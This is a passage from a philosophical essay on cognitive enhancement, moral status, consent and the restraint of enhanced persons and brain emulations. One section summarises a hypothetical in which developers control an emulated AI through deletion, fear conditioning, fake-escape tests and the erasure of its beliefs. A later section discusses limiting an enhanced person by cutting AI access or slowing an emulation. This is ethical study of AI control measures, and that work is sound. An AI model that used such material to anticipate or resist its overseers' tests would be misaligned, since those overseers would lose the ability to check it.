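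People already differ greatly in how well they reason, but a professor of logic has no stronger right to life than someone who struggles to read a train timetable. The engineer would reason better than either and would still be a person like them. Buchanan accepts that beings with much better moral capacities might be more admirable than us, but denies that this would give them a higher status.

### McMahan's second threshold

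McMahan (2009), in *Cognitive Disability and Cognitive Enhancement*, suspects that Buchanan is right about people who merely have more of the usual abilities, but thinks enhancement might also produce new ones. Self-awareness and the ability to act for reasons seem to have emerged as evolution improved several simpler capacities that animals have. Enhancement might similarly allow "supra-persons", for example, to directly experience other people's mental states while reflecting on them from their own point of view, which could make them much better moral agents than empathy makes us.

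McMahan also points out that hardly anyone thinks people are literally inviolable. Suppose it is permissible to kill one innocent person if that is the only way to save about a thousand others from murder. If supra-persons had a higher status, it might be permissible to kill an ordinary person to save only 900 supra-persons. Killing one supra-person might be permissible only if it saved 1,100 or even 2,000 ordinary people.

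He admits that these speculations prove nothing, but he takes them seriously mainly because the alternative looks suspiciously convenient. Humans place themselves above every animal because of their mental abilities, and then declare that no further improvement in those abilities could place anyone above humans.

Buchanan's view has a good answer to this. Unlike a sheep, an ordinary person can ask the engineer why she is sacrificing them, understand at least part of her explanation and object to it. A large difference in intelligence does not by itself end that relationship. The answer is weaker if ordinary people can assess the engineer's reasons no better than a sheep could.

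### Agar's case against creating post-persons

Agar (2012), in *Why is it possible to enhance moral status and why doing so is wrong*, goes further than McMahan. He thinks that beings of higher moral status, whom he calls post-persons, are probably possible and that nobody should create them.

Agar first questions Buchanan's threshold. A language school might put students into beginner, intermediate and advanced classes. Small differences within the intermediate class do not matter, but a student who improves enough moves up. Personhood could be like the intermediate class, with all existing humans in it and room for another class above. Agar finds this likely because philosophers already recognise three levels, for rocks, sentient animals and persons, and he would be surprised if the third were the last, since practical reasoning has no obvious upper limit.

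Nobody can say what would qualify someone for the fourth level. Agar expects this, because if the qualification is a way of reasoning, anyone who fully understood it would already have it. He therefore thinks ordinary people should defer to sincere, much cleverer beings about moral status, as students defer to better mathematicians.

This is the least convincing part of his argument. A mathematician gains nothing if her students believe that 0.999... equals 1, whereas post-persons would benefit from their own judgement. Sincerity is not enough protection against this bias, since people in experiments sincerely adjust their principles to suit their position. Three examples are also a small sample for predicting a fourth.

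In the second half of his paper, Agar assumes that post-persons would behave perfectly but argues that they might still be morally entitled to sacrifice ordinary people. Humans do not allow lethal experiments on one person to find treatments for others, but many accept such experiments on rhesus monkeys. Agar suggests that persons have this protection only because nobody ranks above them. If so, they would lose it once post-persons existed, and post-persons with diseases of their own might find their human relatives ideal subjects for experiments. Since nobody has a duty to create post-persons, Agar concludes that people should avoid the danger by not creating them.

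Anyone who thinks people have this protection because they can reason will reject that step, since the arrival of post-persons would not make anyone else less able to reason. *The Harms of Status Enhancement Could Be Compensated or Outweighed* (Douglas 2012) raises a different problem. Humans have probably made life worse for monkeys, but humans often mistreat monkeys, whereas Agar assumes that post-persons never mistreat anyone. Morality might require post-persons to compensate ordinary people enough to leave them no worse off.

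Douglas adds that post-persons might have extremely rich lives, which would be valuable in themselves. He imagines a godlike observer deciding whether to add humans to a world with only other animals. The animals would be worse off, but it is not clear that adding humans would be wrong. *Is Agar biased against 'post-persons'?* (2013) similarly objects that Agar's argument favours ordinary persons.

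Unlike the godlike observer, who is not one of the animals, existing people would be deciding whether to make themselves easier to sacrifice. They would wrong nobody by declining to create the new beings, because a being that never exists has no complaint. They can reasonably refuse this risk even if the new beings would have wonderful lives.

In practice, a false belief that enhanced people matter more morally may be a greater danger than their actually mattering more. Sparrow, in *Egalitarianism and Moral Bioenhancement*, worries that a technology that could reliably identify some people as more moral by their biology would seriously challenge the ideal of equality. Clever people have claimed political privileges on much weaker grounds. In 1861 John Stuart Mill, who wanted far more people to have the vote, also proposed extra votes for the better educated. Many British graduates could vote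 twice, once at home and once for a university seat, until Parliament ended the practice in 1948.

### Fair access and the liberal case

If everyone has the same moral status, enhancement should not be a privilege of the rich. How unfair unequal access would be depends partly on what people use enhancement for. A job applicant who becomes cleverer and gets the post takes it from someone else, and if all the applicants become equally cleverer, their ranking stays the same. But a discovery that cures a disease can help everyone. *Moral Enhancement* describes the objection that more intelligent people would beat others to jobs or discriminate against them, but says this objection is much less persuasive against treatments that give people better motives.

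John Rawls's theory of justice can help separate these effects. Rawls allowed some people to be richer than others if the inequality benefits the worst off and everyone has a fair chance at the better positions. He did not allow unequal basic political rights in return for more wealth. Under these principles, the engineer might be allowed a large income if her work helps the poor, but her inventions would not entitle her to extra influence over elections.

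Equal access also requires more than equal ownership. Erler and Müller point out that some people may benefit more than others from the same device because they know more about using it, or because the software reads their brain signals better. Training would help with the first problem but not the second.

The liberal case for enhancement starts from the freedom of adults to decide how to live. They may study for years, climb dangerous mountains or have cosmetic surgery without having to convince officials that these choices are wise. Many liberals see no reason to treat a brain implant differently if the user understands the risks and does not harm others. Critics such as Michael Sandel and Francis Fukuyama object to enhancement itself, and Douglas takes them to be arguing that political institutions should prohibit or discourage it. A liberal can reply that even if someone enhances herself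 out of vanity, governments do not normally prohibit choices for being vain.

This is a good case for enhancement within the human range. It does not establish a right to superintelligence, because liberals also accept limiting freedom in order to protect other people, and a superintelligent person's abilities could affect everyone.

The same principle should protect people who refuse enhancement. Some Chinese schools have tried headbands that claim to measure pupils' attention, and an employer could require similar devices at work. Erler and Müller think such a requirement may be no worse than compulsory training, provided the device stays outside the body, though it might threaten people's privacy or their freedom to let their minds wander. Requiring brain surgery would be much harder to justify. But even without a requirement, people who declined it might stop getting jobs. A society that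 allows enhancement therefore owes those who refuse it a decent living as well as a legal right to refuse.

### Agreeing to become someone else

The first people to be enhanced would face a choice that nobody has faced before. The philosopher L. A. Paul uses the term "transformative experience" for one that teaches a person something she could not have learned otherwise and changes what she cares about. Her best-known example is having a first child. Before the birth, parents can't know what it will be like to love that child, and afterwards they may judge their lives by different standards.

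*On the (Non-)Rationality of Human Enhancement and Transhumanism* (Lyreskog and McKeown, 2022) applies this idea to radical enhancement. A person usually makes a rational choice by comparing how good the outcomes would be for her. If she cannot imagine one of the outcomes, and would judge it by different values once it happened, she cannot compare them reliably. Future parents can at least ask other parents what to expect, but the first person to be given an IQ of 500 would have no one to ask.

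Lyreskog and McKeown accept that someone could rationally choose enhancement out of curiosity. They doubt that their argument justifies a ban, since people are free to have children without knowing what parenthood will be like, but they recommend that several other people help with the decision. Their conclusion is also compatible with valid consent in the medical sense. A patient can agree to a new operation without knowing how life will feel afterwards, if the surgeon honestly explains the risks and what nobody knows. The engineer could consent to enhancement on the same condition.

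Volunteers in medical research are normally protected by the right to withdraw at any time, but the engineer might be unable or unwilling to reverse the enhancement, even if her earlier self would have wanted her to.

Derek Parfit described a similar conflict in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A young Russian nobleman with socialist ideals will inherit large estates in a few years. He signs a document that will give the land to the peasants and that only his wife can revoke. He makes her promise never to revoke it, even if he later begs her to, because he would regard a man without his present ideals as someone else. Years later, he asks her to revoke it. His wife may reasonably feel that she made the promise to a person who no longer exists, and that her middle-aged husband can't release her from it.

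The engineer could leave similar instructions, asking her supervisors to reverse the enhancement if she lost her concern for others. One serious argument against obeying them draws on a view Lyreskog and McKeown discuss, that people with dementia should not be bound by wishes they recorded earlier because they could not have known what their later life would be like. But those wishes mainly concern the patient's own welfare, while the engineer's instructions would also protect other people. Those people have a claim to safety whether it is her earlier or her later self who should decide for her.

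### Children who did not choose

A child cannot consent to being enhanced, so even an honest consent form gives only the parents' consent. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to resist HIV. The consent form had described the experiment to the parents as an AIDS vaccine project. A court later sentenced He to three years in prison.

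A child born through embryo selection would not have existed if her parents had chosen a different embryo, so it is hard for her to say that the choice made her worse off. Editing, however, may change a child who would have existed anyway, so a mistake can harm her. McMahan similarly argues that injuries before birth can damage the strong interests of the adult that the fetus becomes.

Parents already shape their children in many ways, and higher general intelligence would probably give a child more choices. Her freedom is at greater risk if adults create her for a purpose. Some advocates of enhancement hope that a generation of geniuses will save humanity from AI. A girl who grew up knowing this might feel that she had no right to become a violinist. Her parents and teachers would owe her an ordinary childhood and the freedom to disappoint them, even if governments had spent billions on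 the programme.

### Emulations as experimental subjects

The problem may arise with experimental animals before it does with humans. The National Humanities Center's *Enhancing Moral Status?* (2011) points out that researchers would probably test powerful cognitive enhancements on other primates first. If a test succeeded, the animal might acquire the abilities of a person, and therefore the right not to be an experimental subject.

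*Ethics of brain emulations* (Sandberg, 2014) proposes that we assume an emulated animal may have the same mental properties as the original and treat it accordingly. If a laboratory would give a living mouse a painkiller, it should also prevent pain in a simulated one. This precaution may protect some programs that feel nothing, but it can be easy to take, because a developer may be able to block a simulated pain signal without side effects.

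A human emulation would have stronger claims. Improving one through forty rounds of trial and selection, for example, would mean deleting 3,960 copies, each of which might be a person with her own memories and fears. The original volunteer may have agreed to this, but the copies are the ones who would be deleted, and they might object.

*AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment* (Bradley and Saad, 2025) describes a hypothetical company that builds an emulation called Emma from the brain scans of thousands of people and trains her to be safe. The company deletes unsuccessful versions of her and makes her afraid whenever she has an unwanted thought. It lets her believe she has escaped, to see what she will do, and erases her belief that humans should not dominate AI systems. Emma experiences about ten million years during one stage of testing, which takes less than two years in the outside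 world. Afterwards she works without pay or a vote. Bradley and Saad identify ten kinds of wrong in this story, most of which come from measures that developers would adopt for safety.

The company might reply that Emma's life is good overall, or that it could give her enough pleasure to make up for the suffering. Bradley and Saad answer with an example from the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel. Having once supported a colleague's pay rise does not justify stealing $1,000 from her. Similarly, a company cannot compensate a deleted copy by being kind to another one. They conclude that developers should delay such systems until they have resolved these problems.

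Some of the wrongs seem avoidable. A laboratory could pause unsuccessful copies instead of deleting them, since a paused emulation feels nothing and might resume her life later. But she would lose time with the people she knew, and if nobody ever restarted her, the pause would amount to death. The laboratory would need to set aside money for her electricity before making the copy. Deception is harder to avoid, because a safety test may not work if the subject knows about it. Volunteers could agree in advance to some deception, as they do in psychology experiments, but they could not agree to a lifetime of it.

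### Restraining an enhanced person

Other people may sometimes restrain a person who has done nothing wrong. Mary Mallon, a cook in New York, carried typhoid without feeling ill and unknowingly infected the families she worked for. The city confined her in 1907 and released her in 1910, after she promised not to cook again. She broke the promise, and in 1915 investigators traced an outbreak to a maternity hospital where she was working under another name. The city confined her again until she died in 1938.

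Most people accept quarantine in principle, so the engineer's innocence would not rule out restraining her. But Bradley and Saad argue that Emma's makers can hardly claim self-defence, because they knowingly created the danger. They compare killing her to assassinating innocent scientists because they might misuse their abilities. The rest of humanity did not create the danger, so it has a stronger claim to self-defence. The company that enhanced the engineer would still owe her compensation for any freedom she lost.

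How far others may go in limiting an enhanced person's abilities depends on what they would have to take away. If she only commands an AI, they can cancel her access and leave her mind untouched, much as a court takes away a dangerous driver's licence. If she is an emulation, they could run her at ordinary human speed, which would remove one of her main advantages without changing her memories or values. Restoring an earlier copy would be much more serious, because it might amount to killing the person she had become. Others could remove a genetically enhanced person's abilities only by damaging her brain, which seems no more acceptable than doing the same to someone born clever.

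Returning a person to the normal range can also be a loss. Evans (2020) discusses hard cases on the border between disability and "disenhancement", in which the person's starting point matters. In 2010 surgeons gave Rita Leggett, an Australian woman with severe epilepsy, an experimental implant that warned her of seizures, and she came to regard it as part of herself. When the manufacturer ran out of money, she and her husband tried to buy the device, but she had to let doctors remove it. She was no worse off medically than before the trial, yet she felt she had lost part of who she was.

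The engineer should therefore know before the procedure who could limit her abilities, on what evidence and for how long. A committee that could limit them whenever it liked would dominate her, just as she would dominate her neighbours if nobody could stop her. She would need a right to appeal to an independent court, and the committee should have to try the mildest effective measure first. Her supervisors would also have to make the restrictions bearable. When New York released Mallon, it helped her find work in a laundry, which paid less than cooking. The city might have prevented the second outbreak by paying her the difference.
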